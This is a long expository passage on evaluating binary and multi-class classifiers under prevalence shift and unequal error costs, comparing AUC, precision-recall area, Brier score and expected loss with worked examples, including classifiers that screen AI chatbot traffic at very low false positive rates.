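Prevalence can change between testing and use, just as costs can. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the example of a case-control study, where researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease. A model trained on such data may later be used in a population where 1% of people have the disease.

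### Which metrics move

Prior shift, which machine learning papers often call label shift, is a change in prevalence that leaves the distribution of scores within each class the same. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, give the example of an outbreak, in which more people have the disease than before but it causes the same symptoms.

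FPR and FNR are each computed within a single class, so they don't change with the class ratio. Balanced accuracy and the AUC depend only on those two rates, so they don't change either. Metrics that pool the two classes generally do change. The table shows models A and B with their original scores and a threshold of 1/2, first with balanced classes and then at 1% prevalence.

| Metric | A at 50% | A at 1% | B at 50% | B at 1% |
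|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| FNR | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AUC | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.029 | 1 | 1 |
| Error rate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| Brier score | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.083 |

A's error rate and Brier score don't change with the class ratio only because A does equally badly on both classes. At the new ratio, those scores are poor. Forecasting 1% for every case gives a Brier score of 0.0099, compared with 0.167 for A. Never flagging a case gives an error rate of 1%, compared with 25% for A, and only 2.9% of A's flags are correct.

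### Correcting the scores

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case with score s is positive are

[π/(1−π)] · f₁(s)/f₀(s).

The second factor compares the score densities of the two classes, and prior shift leaves it alone. If the prevalence goes from π to π′, then

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1−π′)] / [π/(1−π)].

So a calibrated model needs no retraining. The user multiplies the odds of each score by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones. If prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, the user divides the odds by 99. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.01, 0.9 becomes 0.083, and 0.99 becomes 0.5.

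With equal costs, the user should therefore flag a case only if its old score is at least 0.99. At that threshold, A has an FPR of 0.0001 and an FNR of 0.98. Its error rate is 0.0099, compared with 0.0100 for never flagging. In a population of a million, A would flag 298 people, 199 of them correctly, and miss the other 9,801 positives. The corrected scores have a Brier score of 0.0094, only about 6% better than forecasting 1% for everyone. Correction fixes the probabilities but doesn't make A useful for this user. B does much better, with an error rate of 0.004, because its "yes" results are still always right.

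At 1% prevalence, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cost ratio cancels the class ratio, so the skew (the share of the loss weight that falls on false positives) is 1/2 again. The best threshold on the old scale returns to 1/2, and the skew-scaled losses are 0.25 for A and 0.20 for B, exactly as with balanced classes and equal costs. A beats B when the skew is below 0.4, which requires a miss to be more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm with balanced classes, but more than about 149 times as bad at 1% prevalence.

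The AUC reflects none of this. The AUC does enter the expected loss of a user who flags a share 1−c of cases, π(1−π)(1−2AUC) + 1/3, but the factor π(1−π) shrinks from 0.25 with balanced classes to 0.0099 at 1% prevalence. A gain of 0.1 in AUC therefore lowers the expected loss by 0.05 with balanced classes and by 0.002 at 1% prevalence. At 1% prevalence, going from a random ranking to a perfect one lowers it only from 0.333 to 0.323, because this user flags half the population on average while looking for 1% of it. Averaging the loss over all cases also makes any gain look small when positives are rare. Per positive, the same gain in AUC lowers the loss by 0.1 with balanced classes and by 0.2 at 1% prevalence.

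### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

The correction requires the new prevalence, and users may have plenty of new cases without knowing which are positive. An older method uses the share of cases flagged, r, which is π′TPR + (1−π′)FPR. Solving for the prevalence gives

π′ = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

At a threshold of 1/2, A flags 25.5% of the new population, so the estimated share of positives is (0.255 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1%. The denominator is Youden's index, which is small for a weak model, so dividing by it magnifies any error. If the FPR in the new population were 0.26 but the formula still used 0.25, the estimate would be about 3%.

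Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses the scores themselves:

1. Start with the old prevalence.
2. Correct every score to the current estimate of prevalence.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate, and repeat until it stops changing.

The iteration works because the average of calibrated scores equals the prevalence. If the prevalence estimate is too high, the corrected scores average less than the estimate, so the next estimate is lower. For A, the estimates run 0.50, 0.34, 0.23 and on down towards 0.01. Convergence is slow because A's classes overlap so much. Near the end, each round closes only about 6% of the remaining gap.

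The method uses more of the data than counting flags does. With 10,000 new cases at 1% prevalence, the standard error for A would be about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the older method. An error of 0.4 points is still large relative to a prevalence of 1%, so a user with a weak model and a rare disease needs far more than 10,000 cases.

In their main experiment, Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on balanced artificial data and tested it at prevalences from 10% to 90%. At a true prevalence of 10%, their method estimated 14.7% and the older method estimated 18.1%. Correcting the scores raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got using the true prevalence. They also describe a likelihood ratio test for whether the prevalence has changed, since an unnecessary correction slightly lowers accuracy. The test was significant in all ten runs at every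 prevalence except the training prevalence of 50%, where it was never significant.

They then used three small medical datasets, training on 50 patients from each class and testing at 20% prevalence. Correction raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes and from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disease, but classifying every patient as negative would have been right 80% of the time. Even when corrected with the true prevalence, the two networks reached only 78.3% and 79.1%. Like A with equal costs, they were of little use once positives were rare, even with the best correction.

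The 2002 method depends on the scores being good probabilities, and Alexandari and colleagues point out that those of modern neural networks usually aren't. They recommend first recalibrating the scores on held-out data, with a method that can also correct a systematic tendency to score one class too high. For two classes, this is the same as Platt scaling. They also recommend using the average recalibrated score as the old prevalence, instead of the share of positives in the held-out data, because otherwise the estimate can drift even when nothing has changed. With these steps, the 2002 method generally beat newer versions of the flag-counting approach on images of digits, everyday objects and diabetic eye disease. Saerens and colleagues had warned that the 2002 method might stop at a false optimum, but Alexandari and colleagues showed that the likelihood it maximises is concave and so has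 no false optima.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes a method that relies less on calibration. It first counts the predicted classes of the cases the model is most confident about. It then takes the rest in order of decreasing confidence, correcting each score with the running estimate and adding the predicted class to the count. The method beat the 2002 method on two standard image datasets. But it assumes that the model is confident and right about most cases, which is far from true of a model like A. At 1% prevalence, only 0.03% of A's corrected scores exceed 1/2, so counting predicted classes would greatly underestimate the prevalence.

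### Averaging over a range of prevalences

Someone who will use a model in many places may know only that the prevalence lies between two bounds. Flores and colleagues, in their June 2025 paper on clinical priorities, average over such a range while holding the cost proportion c fixed. They spread the weight evenly over the log-odds of prevalence, because a condition can be ten or more times as common in one population as in another. If the bounds are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, about half the weight falls on each side of 1 in 1,000.

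The average is easy to compute one case at a time. Let h be the score on the balanced-class scale. As the prevalence rises, the corrected score rises with it, and the case gets flagged from the prevalence q at which

q/(1−q) = [c/(1−c)] · [(1−h)/h].

A positive is a miss at every prevalence below q, and a negative is a false alarm at every prevalence above it. Let q̂ be q clipped to the range from a to b. Integrating Q over the range gives

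L = 2 [ (1−c) · (mean over positives of ln((1−a)/(1−q̂))) + c · (mean over negatives of ln(b/q̂)) ] / W,

where W is the width of the range in log-odds. Flores and colleagues state the result for net benefit, which ranks models the same way when c is fixed. Their printed constant is twice too large, since it gives a perfect model with equal costs an average accuracy of 2.

The table applies the formula to A and B when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm (c = 0.01).

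| Prevalence between | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1% | 0.0052 | 0.0031 |
| 1% and 10% | 0.0143 | 0.0166 |
| 0.1% and 10% | 0.0098 | 0.0100 |

B is the better choice when prevalence is below about 1.5% and A is better above that, so they nearly tie over the whole range. Narrowing the range, where possible, helps a user more than any refinement of the metric.

Averaging over costs as well as class ratios would be natural, and according to Flores and colleagues, Hand and Anagnostopoulos had already suggested a double integral. Flores and colleagues don't do this because the formulas would then contain dilogarithms, functions that few practitioners have met, and they leave a simpler approximation to future work. The dilogarithms seem a smaller obstacle than they suggest, because a computer can average Q over a few thousand pairs of c and π without those formulas. It is harder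 to decide which pairs are likely.

They also show that a calibrated model's AUC equals its accuracy, with corrected scores and equal costs, averaged over prevalences. (The printed theorem has a stray factor of 1/2.) The prevalences in this average are one minus the model's own scores on balanced data, so their weights depend on the model. A's average weights all prevalences from 0 to 1 equally, while B's puts a weight of 0.7 on 5/7 and 0.3 on zero. Hand's objection therefore applies here too, with prevalences in place of costs.

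Flores and colleagues apply the idea to scores that predict death in intensive care, comparing African American and Caucasian patients. The AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients. At equal prevalences, however, accuracy was consistently lower for them because the scores were badly miscalibrated for that group. The public dataset is too small to support a general conclusion, but the comparison illustrates how AUCs can miss a problem that affects decisions.

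### The area under the precision-recall curve

When positives are rare, many researchers replace the ROC curve with the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the true positive rate (recall). The area under it is roughly the average precision, which is the mean of the precision values found by setting the threshold at each positive's score in turn. Saito and Rehmsmeier argued for the plot in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015). The stronger claim that the area is the better metric whenever classes are imbalanced has become common advice.

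McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject that advice. They write both areas as averages over the positives, with the threshold t at each positive's score:

- AUC = 1 − mean of FPR(t),
- precision-recall area = 1 − (1−π) · mean of FPR(t)/r(t),

where r(t) is the share of all cases flagged. The precision-recall area therefore weights a false positive more heavily when the model flags few cases, which means near the top of the ranking. Class imbalance has no special role in this difference.

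The ten card payments from the section on cost curves illustrate this. From highest score to lowest, they were fraud, fraud, legitimate, fraud, fraud, legitimate, legitimate, fraud, legitimate, legitimate. Swapping the third and fourth payments corrects a mistake near the top, and swapping the seventh and eighth corrects one near the bottom. Either swap raises the AUC by 0.04, but the first raises the average precision by 0.050 and the second by 0.018.

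For models A and B, the two areas disagree:

| Metric | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, any prevalence | 0.833 | 0.800 |
| Precision-recall area at 50% | 0.833 | 0.862 |
| Precision-recall area at 1% | 0.113 | 0.614 |

At 1% prevalence, B's precision-recall area is more than five times A's. B is far better for a user who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. But for a user who considers a miss 200 times as bad as a false alarm, A's loss is about 17% lower than B's, so the precision-recall area ranks the wrong model first. McDermott and colleagues accordingly recommend the precision-recall area where false positives are the worse error, such as when choosing a few candidate molecules for expensive laboratory tests, and the AUC where misses are worse, as in early cancer screening.

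They also recommend the AUC when nobody knows how a model will be used, arguing that it gives equal credit for correcting any mistake. This argument is weaker, because giving equal credit for each pair of cases does not give equal weight to each plausible cost.

They also prove a result about fairness. If two groups differ enough in prevalence and the model is calibrated for the low-prevalence group, the correction that most improves the precision-recall area will almost certainly be in the high-prevalence group. In simulations with prevalences of 5% and 1%, choosing among random changes to a model by precision-recall area improved the model for the 5% group but lowered its AUC for the 1% group. Choosing by AUC improved the model for both groups. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but the bias towards the high-prevalence group grew with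 the gap in prevalence. The evidence of harm in practice is therefore modest, but consistent with the theorem.

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the common claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They drew scores from fixed distributions for 10,000 cases, with 1, 9 or 99 negatives per positive, and repeated this 1,000 times. The AUC stayed constant, but the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. At a single point on one ROC curve, precision was 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. Subtracting or dividing by the precision-recall area of a random ranking doesn't remove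 the effect, because the size of the effect depends on the shape of each model's ROC curve. For users who care about the top of the ranking, they propose the partial AUC over low false positive rates. Like the precision-recall area, it separates models that differ there, but it doesn't change with prevalence.

Van Calster and colleagues say that when classes are imbalanced, the area under the precision-recall curve is usually lower than the AUC because the two measure different things, not because the AUC overstates performance.

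*VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a method for imbalanced classification, repeats the older advice that the AUC can mislead under severe imbalance. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a heart rhythm disorder, is more careful. It selects models by average precision because a screening tool acts on the highest-ranked cases, but notes that average precision isn't comparable between datasets with different prevalences. It also reports the AUC as a summary that doesn't depend on prevalence.

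With 471 negatives for every positive, even a user who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm has a skew of 0.82, and should flag only cases with high scores. The AUC gives most of its weight to thresholds that this user would never choose. It stays the same under prior shift, which makes it a good description of a ranking, but it can't show that the best threshold changes with prevalence. The precision-recall area does change with prevalence, but it doesn't account for anyone's error costs. A loss computed at the expected prevalence and over a plausible range of costs reflects both.

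### Costs that depend on prevalence

If costs and prevalence both vary, their averages aren't enough, because the skew depends on how they combine. Lombardo and colleagues observe that the most costly error is often the one on the rarer class. When it is, balancing the classes in a dataset can happen to lower costs, even though balancing by itself suits only users whose c is close to π.

Prevalence can also change the costs directly. During an epidemic, each false alarm may take a bed or a test that a sick person needs, which raises c. When an infectious disease is nearly eliminated, a single miss can start a new outbreak, which lowers c. Both effects make c higher when the disease is common and lower when it is rare.

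Suppose a model will serve two clinics of equal size, one with a prevalence of 2% and the other with 20%. A miss is 98 times as bad as a false alarm in one clinic and 8 times as bad in the other. The table shows the average loss for both ways of matching these cost ratios to the clinics, with scores corrected for prevalence.

| Relation between costs and prevalence | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
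| Misses are worst where the disease is rare | 0.066 | 0.079 |
| Misses are worst where the disease is common | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Unrelated (all four combinations equally likely) | 0.044 | 0.047 |

Every row uses the same prevalences and costs but pairs them differently, and A is better in the first row while B is better in the second. In the first row, the skew is 1/3 in both clinics because the costs offset the difference in prevalence. In the second, the skews are 0.86 and 0.04, and B's advantage at 0.86 is much larger than A's at 0.04. Choosing between A and B therefore takes a short list of realistic settings, each with its own prevalence and costs, rather than a separate range for each quantity.

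### When the scores shift within a class

Under prior shift, positives in the new population look like positives in the old one. This fails if, for example, a model trained on hospital patients with advanced disease screens the public, where most cases are early and harder to detect. FPR, FNR and the AUC can then all change, and reweighting the classes won't give their new values. Saerens and colleagues state explicitly that whoever selected the training data must have chosen cases by class and not by features.

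Flores and colleagues link the condition to the direction of cause and effect. If the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, the features of each class can stay stable while the prevalence changes. If the features cause the outcome, as today's atmosphere causes tomorrow's rain, it is more natural to expect the probability of the outcome given the features to stay stable. In that case, scores remain calibrated in the new population, and correcting them for prevalence is a mistake.

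The mistake can be large. Suppose model A estimates risk from causes such as age and smoking, and the new population is younger. Each score still corresponds to the same risk, but low scores are more common, and the score density is now 2(1−s). The prevalence falls from 1/2 to 1/3. At a threshold of 1/2, FPR falls from 0.25 to 0.125 and FNR rises from 0.25 to 0.50. The AUC falls from 0.833 to 0.80. Under prior shift to the same prevalence, FPR, FNR and AUC would not have changed.

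Suppose someone assumes prior shift and estimates the new prevalence without labels. The new scores have density 2(1−s), which was the score density of the negatives in the old data. Both estimation methods therefore give a prevalence of zero, although a third of the new population is positive. The correction then sets every score to zero, and the Brier score doubles from 0.167 to 0.333. With enough cases, the likelihood ratio test would indicate that the prevalence had changed, and the unlabelled scores would not reveal the error, because they fit the assumed model perfectly.

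Telling the two situations apart requires labels or knowledge of what causes what. Here, labels for 100 random cases would include about 33 positives, whereas the estimate predicted none. At 1% prevalence, 100 labels would usually contain one positive or none, so checking the assumption takes the most work when positives are rare, which is also when the correction matters most.

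## How well the proxies hold up in practice

Every metric described so far equals the expected loss of some user. A published ranking of models helps other users only if it would also hold under a different metric and the test set is large enough to support a ranking.

### What researchers report

Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). Among papers with a two-class classifier, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL only 33.6% did, while 78.8% reported the AUC. The area under the precision-recall curve appeared in 27.7% of the CHIL papers, 8.7% at ICML and 2.9% at FAccT.

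Few papers used proper scoring rules. The survey reports that fewer than 15% used the Brier score, though another passage says that at most 5% of ICML papers used any proper scoring rule. More than half of the ICML and FAccT papers used a metric that equals expected loss only for people who keep the threshold fixed and whose two error costs are equal on average.

The shares for accuracy and AUC are probably about right, but the share for the Brier score is doubtful. A small language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read each paper and filled in a form. Its instructions included looking for the Brier score, but the form's list of metrics left out both the Brier score and net benefit. Haiku therefore had to record either metric under another name, such as mean squared error, or leave the paper out. A larger model then reread only the papers in which Haiku had found a two-class classifier, so it couldn't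 recover papers that Haiku had missed. The researchers checked only a handful of papers. They found the entries for accuracy and the two area-under-curve metrics reliable, but said that precision and recall sometimes required judgement.

Flores and colleagues also argue that most of these papers concern case-by-case decisions, for which the AUC is a poor fit. The larger model's answers supported this, but the researchers left the result out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning. The survey is good evidence of which metrics researchers report, but much weaker evidence that they report the wrong ones.

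### How often the winner changes

The choice of metric would matter little if metrics nearly always agreed. Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Modroiu (2009), in *An experimental comparison of performance measures for classification*, ran six learning methods on 30 small and medium datasets, testing each method 100 times per dataset by cross-validation. They recorded 18 metrics each time. For every dataset they then measured how similarly two metrics ranked the 600 results, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The averages over the 30 datasets include these:

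| | AUC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| AUC | | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Brier score | | | 0.63 |

Log loss agrees least with the other measures, partly because it penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. Ferri and colleagues replaced probabilities of zero with 0.00001 to keep the log loss finite, but one confident mistake still counted as much as about 17 forecasts of 50%. Agreement was much weaker on datasets with unequal classes.

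These correlations probably overstate how closely the metrics agree about models. The 600 results differ in test cases as well as learning method, and an easy set of test cases improves every metric.

*Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) compared 41 classification methods on eight sets of loan data. An earlier working paper by Lessmann, Seow and colleagues compared how four metrics ranked the methods on seven datasets. One group of 24 methods forms 276 pairs. When each method's rank was averaged over the datasets, the AUC and the H-measure ordered six of those pairs differently. The AUC differed from accuracy on about 12 pairs and from the Brier score on about 91.

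Hand's objection to the AUC therefore made almost no difference here. Lessmann and colleagues conclude that it is safe to keep using the AUC for credit scorecards, though they see little reason to when the H-measure is available. Averaging over seven datasets hides some disagreements, such as the one between Hand's two regressions on bank customers.

Accuracy also stayed close to the AUC because it depended only on how each model ranked the applicants. Lessmann and colleagues had no cost figures for most of the datasets, so they set each threshold to flag the same share of applicants as had defaulted in the training data.

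AUC and the Brier score seem to rank models differently mostly because of calibration. Neural networks ranked fourth by AUC but fifteenth by the Brier score, while logistic regression ranked tenth by AUC and fourth by the Brier score. A bank that recalibrates its scores would recover much of what the neural network loses. The benchmark's other group combined many models after converting their outputs to probabilities with Platt scaling. In that group, the rank correlation between AUC and the Brier score was 0.54, compared with 0.34 in the first. This fits the calibration explanation, although the two groups also differ in other ways.

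The Brier score can also make a useless model look better than it is. One type of decision tree had an AUC of exactly 0.500 in every run on three of the datasets, which suggests that it gave all applicants the same score. It ranked 22nd of 24 by AUC but 11th by the Brier score. If 4% of borrowers default, giving everyone a score of 4% results in a Brier score of 0.038, and a model that ranks borrowers well but overstates their risk can easily do worse.

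*TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026), the newest large comparison, tested 23 models on 94 biology and medicine datasets, from health records to genetics. On the 48 datasets with two classes, the model with the highest AUC was not the best by precision-recall area on 19 datasets, by Brier score on 26 and by log loss on 28. AUC agreed less with the Brier score and log loss where the classes were imbalanced.

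Two features of the study's design make it less alarming that the winner changed on more than half of the datasets. The researchers chose each model's settings by its AUC on validation data, which does nothing to encourage good probabilities. The ten models with the best average ranks across the benchmark also did not differ significantly from one another. The winner on a given dataset therefore often wins by chance over others that are nearly as good, and a second metric can easily favour one of those instead. The number of changed winners also doesn't show how much anyone would lose by picking the wrong model.

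*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) compares five classifiers on a single dataset by four metrics, and no two metrics give the same order. A random forest, for example, came second by the Brier score and fourth by AUC. But a recalibrated neural network came first on three of the metrics and missed first place on the fourth by only 0.7339 to 0.7343, so any of the four would have been a good way to pick a single model.

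The disagreement is more serious for people who compare ways of handling imbalanced data. *FILM* (2025) reports practically no agreement between F1 and the AUC about which method is better, whereas F1 and accuracy were quite similar. One likely reason is that many of these methods add real or synthetic examples of the rare class to the training data. This raises the model's scores but may not change their order, in which case F1 and accuracy at a fixed threshold can change while the AUC stays the same. A user who could have lowered the threshold instead would gain little from such a method.

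### Few positives, wide ranges

Sometimes the winner changes only because of sampling error, and the number of positives usually limits how precise the estimates are. Suppose again that 1% of cases are positive and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so the skew-scaled losses are 0.25 for A and 0.20 for B. The table shows roughly where 95% of the estimates would fall across many test sets of each size.

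| Cases | Positives | AUC of A (true value 0.833) | Loss of A (0.25) | Loss of B (0.20) | Average KS of a useless model (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.71 to 0.96 | 0.12 to 0.38 | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.82 to 0.85 | 0.24 to 0.26 | 0.18 to 0.22 | 0.02 |

A test set of 1,000 cases with only ten positives is too small to show whether A is a mediocre model or an excellent one. The true AUCs of A and B differ by 0.033. If the two models' errors are unrelated, it takes about 350 positives, or 35,000 cases, for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

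The last column applies to people who choose the best threshold on the test data. Uninformative scores have a true KS (the largest gap between TPR and FPR) of zero, but with ten positives the measured KS still averages 0.18. The best-threshold loss then looks like 0.41 when it is really 0.50.

Extreme costs make loss estimates unstable even when the classes are balanced. At c = 0.01, A is very slightly better than flagging everyone, with a loss of 0.0099 against 0.0100. On a test set with 500 positives and 500 negatives, A misses no positives about 95% of the time, and its measured advantage is then about twice the true one. In nearly all the other samples it misses one positive, and its measured loss of 0.0118 makes it look much worse than flagging everyone. Metrics that weight such costs heavily, such as log loss, have the same instability.

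The credit benchmark shows the same dependence on the number of positives in real data. The standard deviation of the random forest's AUC was 0.013 on the German loan data, which has 1,000 applicants and 300 bad risks, and 0.007 on a British dataset with 30,000 applicants and about 1,200 bad risks. The British data have 30 times as many applicants, but the standard deviation was only about half as large, as one would expect with four times as many bad risks.

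On the German data, the random forest had an AUC of 0.789 and logistic regression 0.784, a gap smaller than either standard deviation. Those standard deviations understate how much AUC would vary across new samples, because Lessmann and colleagues got them by repeatedly splitting the same 1,000 applicants in half. Hanley and McNeil's formula for new samples gives a standard error of about 0.02 for a test half with 150 bad risks.

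### Rare harmful behaviour in AI systems

Companies that offer AI chatbots and agents run classifiers on their traffic to find requests for help with crimes or signs that a model is misbehaving. Nearly all of the traffic is harmless, so a false positive rate of 1% can produce far more false alarms than there are real cases. A natural measure is the share of harmful cases that a classifier catches at a fixed, very low false positive rate.

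The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate is directly linked to expected loss. Two classifiers with the same false positive rate raise the same number of false alarms, so the one that catches more positives has the lower loss at every cost proportion and every prevalence. The user has to choose only the false positive rate.

The AUC can give the opposite ranking. Suppose two classifiers produce normally distributed scores, and both give harmless conversations a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Classifier X gives harmful conversations a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Classifier Y gives them a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2, because it detects some kinds of harm easily and misses others. The AUC is 0.92 for X and 0.87 for Y.

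| False positive rate | Harmful cases caught by X | Harmful cases caught by Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 73% |
| 1% | 37% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 38% |

Y catches more harmful conversations than X whenever the false positive rate is below about 7%. With a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, a false positive rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 false alarms a day. At that rate, X catches 14 of the harmful conversations and Y catches 38. X's higher AUC comes from false positive rates that produce tens of thousands of false alarms a day, more than any review team could check.

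*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents that build predictive models, gives an example in which the classifier with the higher AUC would find fewer positives. Two runs of the same agent on the same language model produced classifiers with AUCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471. In the paper's hypothetical deployment, a team receives a million cases a month, 1% of them positive, and can review 5,000. The first classifier would find 562 positives and the second would find 603.

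A quota of 5,000 corresponds here to a false positive rate of about 0.45%. If a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $100, the classifier with the lower AUC saves the team about $16,300 a month compared with reviewing nobody, while the other saves about $11,800. That is a larger gap than one would expect from the two AUCs. These figures assume that the benchmark and the team's cases differ only in prevalence.

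Very low false positive rates are also hard to measure. If ten of 10,000 harmless test cases score above the threshold, the measured rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could be between about 0.05% and 0.18%. Developers can narrow this range by testing on more harmless traffic, which is plentiful. Harmful cases are scarcer, and test sets often contain staged ones. Real attackers may word their requests differently, especially once they learn what the classifier catches, so the true miss rate may be higher than the measured one.

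### Costs that vary from case to case

When every miss costs the same, the number of misses determines their total cost. In card fraud, the cost of a miss depends on the payment. In Elkan's example, missing a fraudulent payment of x dollars costs the bank 20 + x dollars. Suppose a test set has 100 fraudulent payments, 90 of $10 and ten of $1,000. One model misses ten of the small payments, which costs $300. Another misses the ten large ones, which costs $10,200. Both have an FNR of 0.10, and if their false alarms also match, they have the same accuracy, F1, net benefit and weighted accuracy. Using the average cost of a miss, $129, would give an estimate of $1,290 for both models.

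Lombardo and colleagues split the total cost into the amount predicted from average costs and the sum of the deviations from those averages in the cases the model gets wrong. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the amounts at stake, the deviations tend to cancel.

One study used simulated telecoms customers and simulated borrowers who might default to test how much variation in error costs matters. In half or more of the lending scenarios, the standard deviation of the cost of a false positive was more than twice its mean. Still, metrics that used the right average costs ranked the outcomes in nearly the same order as the true total cost did. The simulated classifiers flagged customers at random, so the results can't show how well average costs work for a fraud model that is systematically bad at spotting large payments.

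A bank can avoid guessing a cost distribution by keeping the amount with each test payment. It computes c for that payment, flags the payment if the score is at least c, and adds up what the mistakes would have cost. This also accounts for any relation between the amount, the score and the chance of fraud. This is harder in medicine, where costs depend on each patient's preferences and few datasets record them.

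The benefits of correct decisions can vary too. In the cost model of Flores and colleagues, a flag costs the same whether or not the case is positive, which they list among the limits of their method. This assumption can fail for biopsies. Suppose an untreated cancer does 100 units of harm and a biopsy does a healthy man 10. A man with cancer goes on to have surgery, so being flagged does him 40 units of harm. The net cost of a miss is then 60, and c is 10/70, or 0.14. If we counted only the biopsy, c would be 0.10, and a range of thresholds built around that figure would be too low.

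For some patients the net cost of a miss is negative. A man of 90 with a slow-growing cancer may be better off if nobody finds it, because treatment would harm him more than the disease. If so, his c lies outside the range from 0 to 1, and the right decision is not to treat him, however high his risk is. Lombardo and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a correct decision always costs less than a wrong one. Averaging over c from 0 to 1 excludes them too, so a screening programme that includes many very old people can look more useful than it is.

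### More than two classes

With K classes, the user needs a cost for each combination of true class and decision. Subtracting the cost of the correct decision for each class leaves K(K−1) costs. Only their ratios affect decisions, so there is one free number (c) with two classes, five with three classes and 89 with ten.

A single threshold can't express the best decision either. Suppose an emergency doctor can send a patient home, admit them to a ward or send them to intensive care, and these are the right decisions for healthy, mildly ill and severely ill patients respectively. The table gives the cost of each decision.

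| True state | Probability | Home | Ward | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Mildly ill | 0.3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Severely ill | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Expected cost | | 11.5 | 2.2 | 7.5 |

The ward is the best choice, although the patient is probably healthy. Changing any of the six costs can move the boundaries between the three decisions.

Many researchers sidestep the costs with a multi-class version of the AUC that Hand and Till proposed in 2001. Ferri and colleagues include it among their 18 metrics. For two classes j and k, let AUC(j, k) be the chance that a random case from class j has a higher score for class j than a random case from class k has. The metric is the average over all ordered pairs of classes:

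M = [1 / (K(K−1))] · Σ AUC(j, k), summed over all j ≠ k.

With two classes, M is the ordinary AUC. Like the AUC, it doesn't depend on class frequencies. Other versions compare each class with all the rest, or weight the classes by how common they are. Ferri and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between the four versions they tried, so the choice among them rarely matters.

The link between AUC and expected loss doesn't carry over to more than two classes. The two-class AUC gives the loss of a user who flags a random share of cases. Each AUC(j, k) could describe such a user only if every case were known to belong to class j or class k, which nobody choosing among three classes knows. Averaging the pairwise AUCs also treats every confusion between classes as equally serious.

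Suppose one model separates severely ill patients perfectly from everyone else but has an AUC of 0.7 in both directions between healthy and mildly ill patients. Another separates the mildly ill perfectly from everyone else but has an AUC of 0.7 in both directions between healthy and severely ill patients. M is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.7)/6 = 0.90 for both. With the costs in the table, the second model is far more dangerous because it confuses healthy and severely ill patients, a mistake that can cost 100.

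The Brier score keeps more of its meaning when there are several classes. With K classes, it adds up the squared differences between each class's predicted probability and the outcome (1 for the true class and 0 for the others). Each class's share of this sum is a two-class Brier score, so it equals the average loss of users who ask only whether a case belongs to that class, with c uniform from 0 to 1. The total is therefore the combined loss of K groups of users making yes-or-no decisions, not the loss of a doctor who must pick one of three options.

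Averaging over classes adds further assumptions about the relative cost of errors. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) lists unequal class frequencies in multi-class problems among four common conditions under which metrics disagree, because researchers can average in two ways. Suppose that three classes have 900, 90 and 10 cases, and a model gets 95%, 50% and 10% of them right. Pooling all cases (micro-averaging) gives an accuracy of 0.90, and averaging the three class accuracies (macro-averaging) gives 0.52. Micro-averaging weights every mistake equally, while macro-averaging gives a mistake on the smallest class 90 times the weight of one on the largest, because it weights mistakes by inverse class size, as balanced accuracy does with two classes.

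Flores and colleagues leave the multi-class extension of their method to future work, but one can still write down several plausible cost matrices, use the model's probabilities to choose the decision with the lowest expected loss under each, and average the losses. It is still best to report honest probabilities, because they lead to the right decision under every matrix. The uniform distribution over c, however, has no multi-class counterpart. With 89 free ratios, the average loss depends on which quantities one chooses to distribute uniformly, so a short list of matrices that real users would recognise is easier to defend.
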